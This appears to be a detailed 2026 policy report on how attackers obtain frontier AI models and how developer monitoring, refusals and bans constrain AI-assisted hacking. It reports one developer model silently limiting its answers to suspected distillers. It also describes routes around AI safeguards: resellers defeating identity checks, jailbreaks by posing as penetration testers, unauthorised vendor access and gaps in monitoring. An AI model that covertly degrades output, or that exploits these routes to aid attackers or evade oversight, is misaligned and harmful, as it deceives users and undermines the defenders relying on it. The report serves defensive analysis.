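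*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. These attributes are more useful here than the labels "state" and "criminal". A rich ransomware group may be able to run a large model more easily than a poor country's intelligence service can. A patient intelligence service can spend a year placing an insider in a company, longer than most gangs would wait.

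### Downloading open weights

States and criminals can download a model whose weights are public without an accomplice or a false identity, and nobody can undo the download. Zhang points out that users can also train harmful skills into a model that lacked them.

Running the largest models takes a computing cluster, but an attacker who doesn't own one can pay a hosting company to run the model. The host may be able to see the attacker's requests, but the developer can't. Many attackers also seem satisfied with weaker models. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that his company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). He said the open models these groups used, such as DeepSeek's, were older and had safeguards that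 were easy to overcome, and that they worked well enough for many of the groups.

Anthropic and OpenAI have no control over who obtains a model whose weights another company publishes. That company can act only before release, as Moonshot did when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits.

### Buying resold or stolen access

On 24 November 2026 Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Many of the attackers used what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are harnesses originally built for authorised security testing. The NCSC says these attacks are cheap because the frameworks work with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. An API is the channel through which software sends requests to a model. A reseller opens accounts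 with the developer and sells access to people the developer would turn away.

The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, the framework that the NCSC said was getting the most attention. So resold access and open models are now part of ordinary attacks. But the NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used each, which matters because a developer can close a resold account but can't cut off access to an open model.

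The best-described part of this market serves mainland China, where Anthropic does not sell access to Claude. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises Zilan Qian's research on the resellers there, who use false or borrowed identities to get past location and identity checks. Their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, and some pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resellers can offer these discounts because they collect free trial credits in bulk, split one subscription among several people, and sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. Some also cheat customers by sending their requests to a cheaper model than the one they paid for.

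A hacker who buys access this way faces some risks and limits that they would avoid by using an open model. The reseller can read the requests and may sell them. The developer's filters and monitoring still apply, because the requests go to the developer's service. The buyer also normally gets the public version of the model, in which the developer tries to block the most dangerous uses. A stolen account belonging to an approved security tester would be worth far more, and the number of such accounts grows as developers admit more defenders.

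Developers can make resale slower and more expensive by checking identities better and closing suspicious accounts. Uren doubts that governments can do much more. The trade is so profitable that sellers would adjust to almost anything short of an outright ban. The US export controls of June 2026 probably would have stopped Chinese buyers, but only because Anthropic had no way to comply except switching both models off for everyone.

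### Entering through a vendor or partner

A handful of people in a private Discord group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. According to Bloomberg's account, retold in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member was a contractor for Anthropic who already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was hosted, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. About two weeks later they were still using the model, reportedly for purposes other than cyberattacks.

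Anthropic said that the breach was confined to the vendor's systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. The group never had the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access after discovering the breach. Anthropic apparently learned of the breach from a report two weeks later, a long delay given that the model can write a working exploit overnight.

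Selective access relies on the developer knowing who its users are. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably access Mythos Preview and that a leak "was bound to happen". For example, if 2,000 people had access and each independently had a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

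Lindner argued that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have too, but he offered no evidence for this. The Discord case shows only that an opening existed. A foreign intelligence service could have used the same opening, and would have been quieter about it.

Ferren writes in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the White House reportedly turned towards the June restrictions because of unauthorised use of restricted models and because people could sometimes get round the safeguards on public models.

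A developer can narrow this route by checking its suppliers, watching for unfamiliar users and limiting how many people have access. Anthropic, for example, caps each organisation at 75 approved users for exploit development. A developer can't close the route while it depends on contractors and partners, and the defenders who most need help, such as hospitals and small utilities, are often the least able to guard an account.

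### Distilling a foreign model

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a small example of distillation from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

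A company that distils another company's model needs a fairly good model of its own, as well as chips and engineers. A ransomware gang has little reason to distil a model when it can download a finished one. The gang still benefits from distillation when a company that has distilled an American model publishes its own model's weights.

American developers began to publish figures in February 2026, when Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, among others, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, according to Uren, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running a larger campaign from 22 April to 5 June, with more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges.

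Over 45 days, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might make. The pattern is visible only when someone compares many accounts, and it is harder to see when the operators also spread requests across several companies' models and cloud services.

#### The September advisory and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the agencies' allegation that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The agencies also accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi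 K3. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". MeriTalk reported that the agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it, and that it probably knew about it.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a normal, neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese open models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears".

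The two governments disagree less about facts than these statements suggest. The American agencies conceded that AI companies commonly distil models, but objected to the scale and concealment. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

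#### How much distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, listing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denied building Kimi K3 by distillation.

The volume of extracted text does not show how much distillation helps. A few billion distilled tokens are a tiny share of the trillions used to train a large model, but developers use them late in training, when the model learns how to carry out tasks. The Shanghai team thought even 10,750 examples were worth the effort.

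The release dates limit how much Moonshot could have used Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it within days under the government's order and restored it at the start of July. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total. Moonshot may have used Fable 5's answers to refine Kimi K3, but it must have built most of the model from its own work or from older American models. Alibaba's alleged campaign ended four days before Fable 5 came out, so it presumably drew on weaker models.

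Fable 5's filters also mostly keep distillers from copying its best answers on exploits, which may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at them. But hacking skill comes with general gains in programming and reasoning, so a rival who copies only the general skills may still get much of the hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success against simulated networks is consistent with that, though Moonshot could also have trained the model for such attacks directly.

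For these reasons, the agencies seem to overstate distillation's role in hacking ability when they call it the core of Chinese strategy. Distillation has probably shortened the lag, but no one has published an estimate of how long the lag would be without it.

#### What developers can do about it

The agencies recommended that American companies detect unusual patterns better, share intelligence with each other and with cloud platforms, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, as MeriTalk reported. But altering answers gives customers, especially security teams, reason to distrust every answer they receive, since any of them might be deliberately worse. Anthropic had already encountered this problem by 11 June, when it apologised after users learned that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to people suspected of trying to replicate the technology, according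 to Ferren.

In an April memo reported by Axios, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that as detection improved, companies that relied on distillation would not be able to sustain the abilities they gained from it. That is plausible for companies that need a steady supply of new answers from the models they copy. But better detection would not affect answers they have already collected or open models they have already released.

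### Stealing the weights

An attacker who stole a model would have the original without waiting for a downloadable equivalent. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had it about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model.

A RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), gave the industry a scale for judging this risk. It sets out five security levels:

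| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet reach level 5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

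When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, and explicitly left out state programmes that targeted the company with novel methods or compromised insiders. The consultancy Gladstone AI had warned in April 2025 that all leading American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Under the 2025 standards, a ransomware gang would probably have failed to steal a leading model, but a well-funded state that made it a priority might well have succeeded. Since then, Mythos Preview has given developers much stronger reasons to spend money on security and foreign intelligence services much stronger reasons to attack.

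One of Anthropic's measures under that standard was to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. This works because the files are so large. Copying out a model of 2.8 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro at eight bits per parameter, would take about six hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second it would take 26 days, during which someone might notice. The limit helps less against an employee who can change it, so it has to be combined with rules that require two people to approve access.

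People inside or close to a company have caused the better-known losses. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, Axios noted. Those secrets, which concerned Google's chips and data-centre software, would help a company build a model, but that is slower than taking a finished one.

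Such cases are little help in estimating how often states succeed. A gang that steals data usually announces the theft to demand payment, but an intelligence service that has a rival's weights has strong reason to keep quiet and use them sparingly.

### Building a model at home

Few countries can train a model near the frontier. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier models. They count only the United States and China as producer states. Russia, Iran and North Korea all run capable hacking operations but have to use models developed elsewhere.

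In 2025 the NCSC judged that only "highly capable state actors" would have the resources to build their own offensive AI models by 2027, and that other attackers would use off-the-shelf ones, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. That judgement holds for training from scratch, but strong open-weight models have since given attackers another option. A team can download one and train it further on its own examples of exploits and intrusions, which needs specialists and hardware but costs far less than building a new model. Russia's intelligence services and a few of the richest criminal groups could plausibly do this.

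### From a Chinese company to Chinese state hackers

Many participants in the American debate assume that China's intelligence services have whatever a Chinese AI company has. This is true of published open-weight models but unimportant, since anyone can download them, including Iran's intelligence services. The assumption matters for models that a company has not yet released and for versions it will never release.

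Chinese law supports the assumption that state hackers can obtain models from Chinese companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a company would find it hard to refuse. But the law is evidence only of what the state could demand, not that hackers have asked for a particular model or that the company has handed it over in a form they can use.

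The most direct public evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). One of the papers, from 2025, was by researchers in the People's Liberation Army's Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and ran that model entirely inside military networks. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown Foundation fellow who analysed more than 60 of the papers, thinks military scientists are systematically capturing Western models' reasoning for use in surveillance, cyber warfare and battlefield decisions.

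The paper shows that a Chinese cyber unit can adapt a domestic model and run it where no developer will see it, but not that the unit had a strong model. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and was long out of date by 2025. Units may publish only their less sensitive work, so their papers could understate the models they have.

But some evidence suggests that state hackers don't always have a comparable model of their own. The Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about 30 organisations in 2025 used Claude Code, which exposed its operation to an American company that detected and reported it. The group would have had an obvious reason to use an equally good Chinese model instead. Perhaps Chinese models weren't good enough then, or perhaps the group worked apart from the agencies that had access to good ones. Such groups have less reason to rely on Claude now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is available.

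American agencies judged that Beijing probably knew about distillation, but a government can tolerate or encourage its companies' commercial tactics without giving its hackers the companies' newest models.

A close relationship with an AI company could still be very useful to a state. An intelligence service close to Moonshot could have obtained Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights before the public did. It could also have asked for the version from before Moonshot reduced the model's skill at writing exploits. That version presumably existed inside the company, at least for a time, and outsiders can't easily learn whether anyone else received it.

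## What monitoring, refusals and account bans can do

A developer should be best able to constrain attackers who use its own service, because it can refuse their requests, study their traffic, close their accounts and warn their victims. Yet some attackers finish before anyone notices, and others return within days of a ban. Most of the public evidence comes from reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026 about users they had caught.

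### The Claude Code espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code. That November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions but did not give an exact number or name the victims.

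People chose the targets, and the group's harness then ran many copies of Claude, each with a technical job such as scanning a network or testing a password. The model mapped a target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and reported to an operator, who decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, it collected passwords, used them to reach other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept detailed records of each operation. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

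Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic based the percentage on the pace and volume of requests but did not publish the calculation. It corrected its public summary the day after publication. It had written that the model made thousands of requests per second, but at the peak the model made thousands in total, often several per second.

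The model was unreliable at hacking. Its results included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check them.

Attackers have repeatedly bypassed the safeguards on public models, and this group did too. Anthropic detected the group because its activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect such campaigns earlier. Anthropic did not say how long the group had been active before mid-September, so outsiders can't judge how quickly the monitoring detected it.

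Just Security noted that the hackers used relatively unsophisticated tools and succeeded only a few times. Anthropic agreed about the tools, which were mostly open-source programs for security testing, but thought this made the case more worrying. If a model can run ordinary tools against 30 organisations at once, a group no longer needs to develop many of its own.

A more serious weakness in the evidence is that Anthropic's report included no technical traces, such as internet addresses or malware signatures, that other security teams could have used to look for the same intruders. Anthropic's own account is the only evidence for the attribution to China, the 80% to 90% estimate and the successful intrusions.

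### From a suspicious request to a warning

Developers now handle most cases in much the same way. An automated filter or an outside tip flags suspicious use, and investigators look for related accounts and try to identify who is behind them. The company then bans the accounts, warns victims, informs governments and other companies, and adjusts its filters to catch similar behaviour.

Refusals come before any of this, and they work best against people who are open about what they want. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases from the previous nine months, describes an Iranian malware developer. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent in later sessions. A determined user can easily try again after a refusal, though repeated refusals can alert investigators.

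Detection has to be very fast to save the first victim. Anthropic reports that one affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation can protect only later victims. Some attackers have had much longer. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* mentions an attack on several Mexican government agencies, beginning in December 2025, in which the attackers used Claude for a month and stole large amounts of data.

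A ban interrupts an attacker for as long as it takes to get another account. If an attacker works for D days before each ban and needs R days to get back in, they are active for D/(D + R) of the time. An attacker who is banned after 30 days and returns in three is active about 91% of the time. If the company bans them after one day instead, that falls to 25%. Identity checks help by making R longer. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it suspects them of reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail.

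Stolen API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to reach a model, weaken both detection and bans. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month in spring 2026, in a campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist broke into at least 14. The requests appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. Cancelling a stolen key cuts off its owner as well as the thief, who may have others.

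Companies also have to decide how long to watch attackers before acting. An immediate ban may spare some victims, but the attackers then know they have been noticed, and the company can no longer see what they do next. Waiting may reveal more accounts and victims, but the attack continues in the meantime.

Warning victims can help them remove intruders from their networks, which an account ban can't do. When Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts, the group lost Claude but not the access it had already gained to other organisations' networks, which only those organisations could cut off. A warning also remains useful if the attackers switch to a different model, because the victims still need to know about the break-in.

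Sharing information between companies is the main way to counter attackers who switch models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that more and more of the users it caught appeared to be using several models. Each company then gets "just a glimpse" of the operation, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Companies sometimes share what they find. In 2026 OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its service after a ban, and the tip led Anthropic to a political propaganda operation in Kenya that was using Claude. But only companies that keep records of their users' activity can take part in such exchanges.

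### After a refusal or a ban

The companies have not published totals for the hackers they ban. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable or new, and said they were not typical. It gave the number of accounts for only some cases, such as the 16 it took from two Iranian surveillance units. OpenAI's 2026 reports have concentrated on scams and propaganda. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of banned accounts that probably came from China. In October, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported bans on accounts behind two more propaganda campaigns. According to Anthropic, Google published a tracker in 2026 on attempts to distil its models. The detailed public evidence about hackers, however, comes mostly from Anthropic.

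Anthropic did not say what the hackers in its September report did after it banned them. It and OpenAI were more forthcoming about other users:

| User | What the company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba, distilling Claude | Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | They quickly moved to a second pool |
| The operator of an AI platform for virus researchers | Anthropic banned all linked accounts | The operator regained access within days and was using new identities within weeks |
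| Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), trying to distil Claude Fable 5's hacking skills | Anthropic's filters degraded the results | Zhipu gave up on Fable 5 and used less guarded American models |
| A user linked to Chinese law enforcement | OpenAI's model refused to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister | The campaign apparently went ahead without the model |
| A consultant building a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Anthropic banned the account | The system stayed in place, running on local models |

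The Alibaba case suggests that bans do little against an organisation with plenty of money and accounts. In June Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges, and in September it put the total for May to July at more than 151 million. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic exposed it, or Anthropic missed most of the exchanges in its first count.

These cases may make bans look less effective than they are. A company learns what a banned user did next only if it detects them again, so it will rarely hear about people who gave up. A small criminal group may also find new accounts harder to obtain than Alibaba did.

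The Zhipu case is more encouraging for developers, because strong filters on the best model forced a well-resourced company to settle for other models. Similarly, when a researcher outside the United States used Claude for work on bird flu, Anthropic found that its biology filters had confined the researcher to its weakest models, which were of limited help. If filters restrict hackers in the same way, those who still have accounts will get less capable help.

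The hacking cases Anthropic found are consistent with this. They all involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

A Russian-speaking gang that had previously attacked hotel booking sites and financial technology companies stole API keys from an AI supplier, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, the gang tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This suggests that withholding a model can stop even persistent criminals, at least for a while, though the Discord group that got into Mythos Preview in April shows that such attempts can succeed.

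### What developers learn about attackers

The strongest argument for monitoring is that it shows defenders what attackers are doing, often while the attackers are still preparing. Investigators normally have to reconstruct an intrusion from traces on a victim's computers, but a developer may be able to see the attackers' instructions, their list of targets and the tools they are building.

Anthropic observed a Russian espionage operation that it linked to the well-known hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and found that the group was particularly interested in military drone technology. It also saw the group use AI to rewrite its malware whenever security products began to recognise it. A victim who found one version of the malware might not have known that the group was already preparing a replacement.

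A developer that sees users searching for security flaws can also warn the manufacturers before anyone exploits them. In one case, Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, used Claude to search security products and network equipment for zero-days and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Anthropic said it shares intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, but did not say whether it had warned the makers of these products.

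A developer can even learn about work done on other companies' models. After the refusal, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement came back to ChatGPT to edit progress reports. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), these reports described an effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running locally. The refusal had not stopped the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but OpenAI learned about this much larger programme because the user came back.

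Anthropic has seen requests from some people who thought they were using Chinese models. It says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. One customer, who Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Another was working with data from a Russian defence agency and exposed valid credentials for a government database.

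Anthropic argues that AI companies now know things about threats that governments don't. That seems right for these cases, but companies can learn these things only while attackers use a service whose owner can see their requests. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, defenders have to learn about the attack from its victims. In August 2026 Taiwan announced that it had suffered an unusual AI-assisted attack, possibly by groups linked to China. According to Just Security, the Israeli company Dream concluded that the attackers had run AI agents in open-source harnesses. The model itself may not have been open, but the public account came from the victim and a security company rather than from a model's developer.

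### Attackers who stay out of sight

The published cases leave out attackers who avoided the companies' services and those the companies failed to catch. If half of AI-assisted attackers used monitored services and the companies detected half of those, the companies would see only a quarter of the total. Nobody has published reliable figures for either share. A fall in reported cases could therefore mean that safeguards had improved or that attackers had moved to unmonitored models.

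Skilled attackers have the most reason to leave monitored services, since they can run their own models and have secrets to protect. Yet the Russian espionage group was still using Claude in 2026, when decent open-weight models were already available, presumably because it thought Claude's abilities or convenience were worth the risk of exposure. It may have decided differently by the end of the year, after Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, but Anthropic's cases stop in August, before that release.

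Developers' safety policies have also paid less attention to highly skilled, well-funded groups. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared the levels of hacking ability at which its members consider extra safeguards. Most of these policies focus on whether a model would let people with little expertise carry out serious attacks, and they generally don't discuss how it would help more capable groups. The Forum suggests that experts may gain less from these tools at first, but acknowledges that they could do great harm with them. A model that can't turn an amateur into a capable hacker could still save an intelligence service a lot of work.

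Another objection is that the companies are reporting on themselves. When Anthropic published its September cases, The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified". The company has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and its investigators are vigilant. It also used the report to argue for vetted access to advanced biology tools, an approach it already takes with hacking.

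The complaint fits the 2025 espionage report better than the 2026 one. For many of the later cases, Anthropic published domains, internet addresses or other traces that outsiders can check. Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Anthropic also reported facts that reflected badly on it, including that Claude had helped with Chinese state surveillance over many sessions without its safeguards intervening. These details make the cases more credible, but they don't show how much the monitoring misses. Anthropic could give a better idea of that by publishing how many attacks it first heard about from a victim or another company.

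## What AI adds for states, organised criminals and amateurs

Hackers can get capable models that no American developer controls. The fourth premise of the argument against relying on developers is that hackers gain enough from these models to matter. This premise isn't obvious, because criminals broke into companies for decades without AI, and intelligence services employ people who write exploits by hand.

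### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is what an attacker can do with a model beyond what their skills, staff and existing tools already allow. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* distinguishes between making attackers faster at things they could already do and letting them do things they couldn't. Either kind of uplift can be large. A gang that goes from one break-in a month to twenty has gained a great deal, even if it uses no new methods.

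The uplift from a model depends on what it is compared with. AI as a whole gives attackers the difference between what they can achieve with the best model they can get and what they can achieve with no model. When one company refuses them a restricted model, they lose only the difference between what they could achieve with that model and with the best substitute. An amateur who depends entirely on AI therefore loses almost nothing from a refusal if a free model can do the same job. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

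Britain's NCSC expected in 2024 that AI would help some types of attacker more than others. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its latest annual review, it judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and at a larger scale.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The best public evidence of what attackers gain from AI concerns Artex, the harness that the NCSC and the FBI warned about in November. A Chinese security engineer published it in the summer of 2026 as a free tool for penetration testing. The user describes a goal in words, and Artex's agents turn it into commands for tasks ranging from scouting the target to copying its data.

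According to an FBI alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), some intruders went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, an IT management company, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

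The FBI dated malicious use of Artex to at least August, when Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack possibly linked to China. But the bureau attributed that early use only to "a variety of malicious cyber actors", so its alert doesn't show that Chinese hackers were involved. The evidence about China comes from companies. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack. Amazon found several groups with links to China using Artex to steal credentials for AI models, which they then used to run the AI that searched for more credentials.

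Artex works with almost any model, including Claude and GPT. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on the copies that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It thought attackers liked them because they were capable enough, cheap, and showed no guardrails when the user presented the work as penetration testing. The FBI gave no percentages, and the mix of models may differ in other cases.

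Most of the attackers using Artex apparently did not use a model comparable to the restricted ones, which matters for the third premise, that hackers will obtain such models. Flash is DeepSeek's cheap line, and even the company's V4-Pro trailed the best public models by months. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were not due until November, too late to explain a rise in attacks that began in September.

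The NCSC's account of the "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September supports this. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the agency judged that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their agents ran tools any typical attacker could already get, as Martin reported. But the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned from their failures at once and cost little to run. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later work. The agency believed that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

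### What the numbers can show

According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in early October.

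But the regulator counts companies' reports, not attacks, and one intrusion at a cloud supplier can lead many of its customers to file. According to Jiji Press' *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), one attack on the firm Plaid on 13 November affected about 2,200 companies. If each had filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more than the 2,094 reports the regulator received from April to mid-October.

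The dates are also imprecise, because companies have to report within three to five days of discovering a breach, which may be long after the intruder got in. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, although attackers had used Artex against Japanese financial institutions. The figures also don't show which breaches involved AI, or which model. Nippon.com's staff wrote that AI probably played a part in many of them, but gave no number of confirmed cases.

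Breaches at business cloud providers in Japan rose that autumn. Jiji Press cites a separate survey by MM Research Institute, which found fewer than ten a month until the summer and 52 in November. The rise is consistent with the FBI's observation that Artex's agents can map which organisations trust each other and break into weakly protected suppliers, but it could also be explained by a few human gangs discovering that suppliers are good targets.

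On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The bureau did not name the agencies attacked or the groups responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the American cyber security agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

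Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses and other traces of Artex, which organisations can compare with their own logs. A match would be much better evidence of AI use than a rise in the number of breaches. However, it would identify the harness but not the model running in it, and the activity might come from a legitimate tester.

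ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) mentions a count of 8,427 Artex control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the developer took the tool down on 8 October. Others had already copied it by then, so the takedown did not stop the tool from spreading. The count does not measure how many people were carrying out attacks, because some of the panels belonged to researchers and authorised testers.

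The timing of an alert can also mislead. The FBI's November alert came out during a run of outages at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation authority. Four days later, *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the outages to Artex.

Published statistics can also miss AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC says today's harnesses are noisy, so defenders notice them easily. But a spy who uses a private model to write an exploit and then breaks in by hand may leave the same traces as one who wrote the exploit unaided. The autumn evidence shows that many attackers now use AI, mostly to do familiar things faster. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

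### What holds each kind of attacker back

#### State services

A leading intelligence service already knows how to break into networks but has limited staff to do it. AI let the operators of the 2025 Claude Code campaign pursue about 30 organisations at once. Even a modest gain in capacity matters because states carry out so many attacks. The head of the NCSC attributed three-quarters of attacks on British infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

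Models can also help a state find more software flaws than its staff have time to look for. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21 flaws, while agents that shared information found 266. An intelligence service with engineers to check such results could stockpile zero-days.

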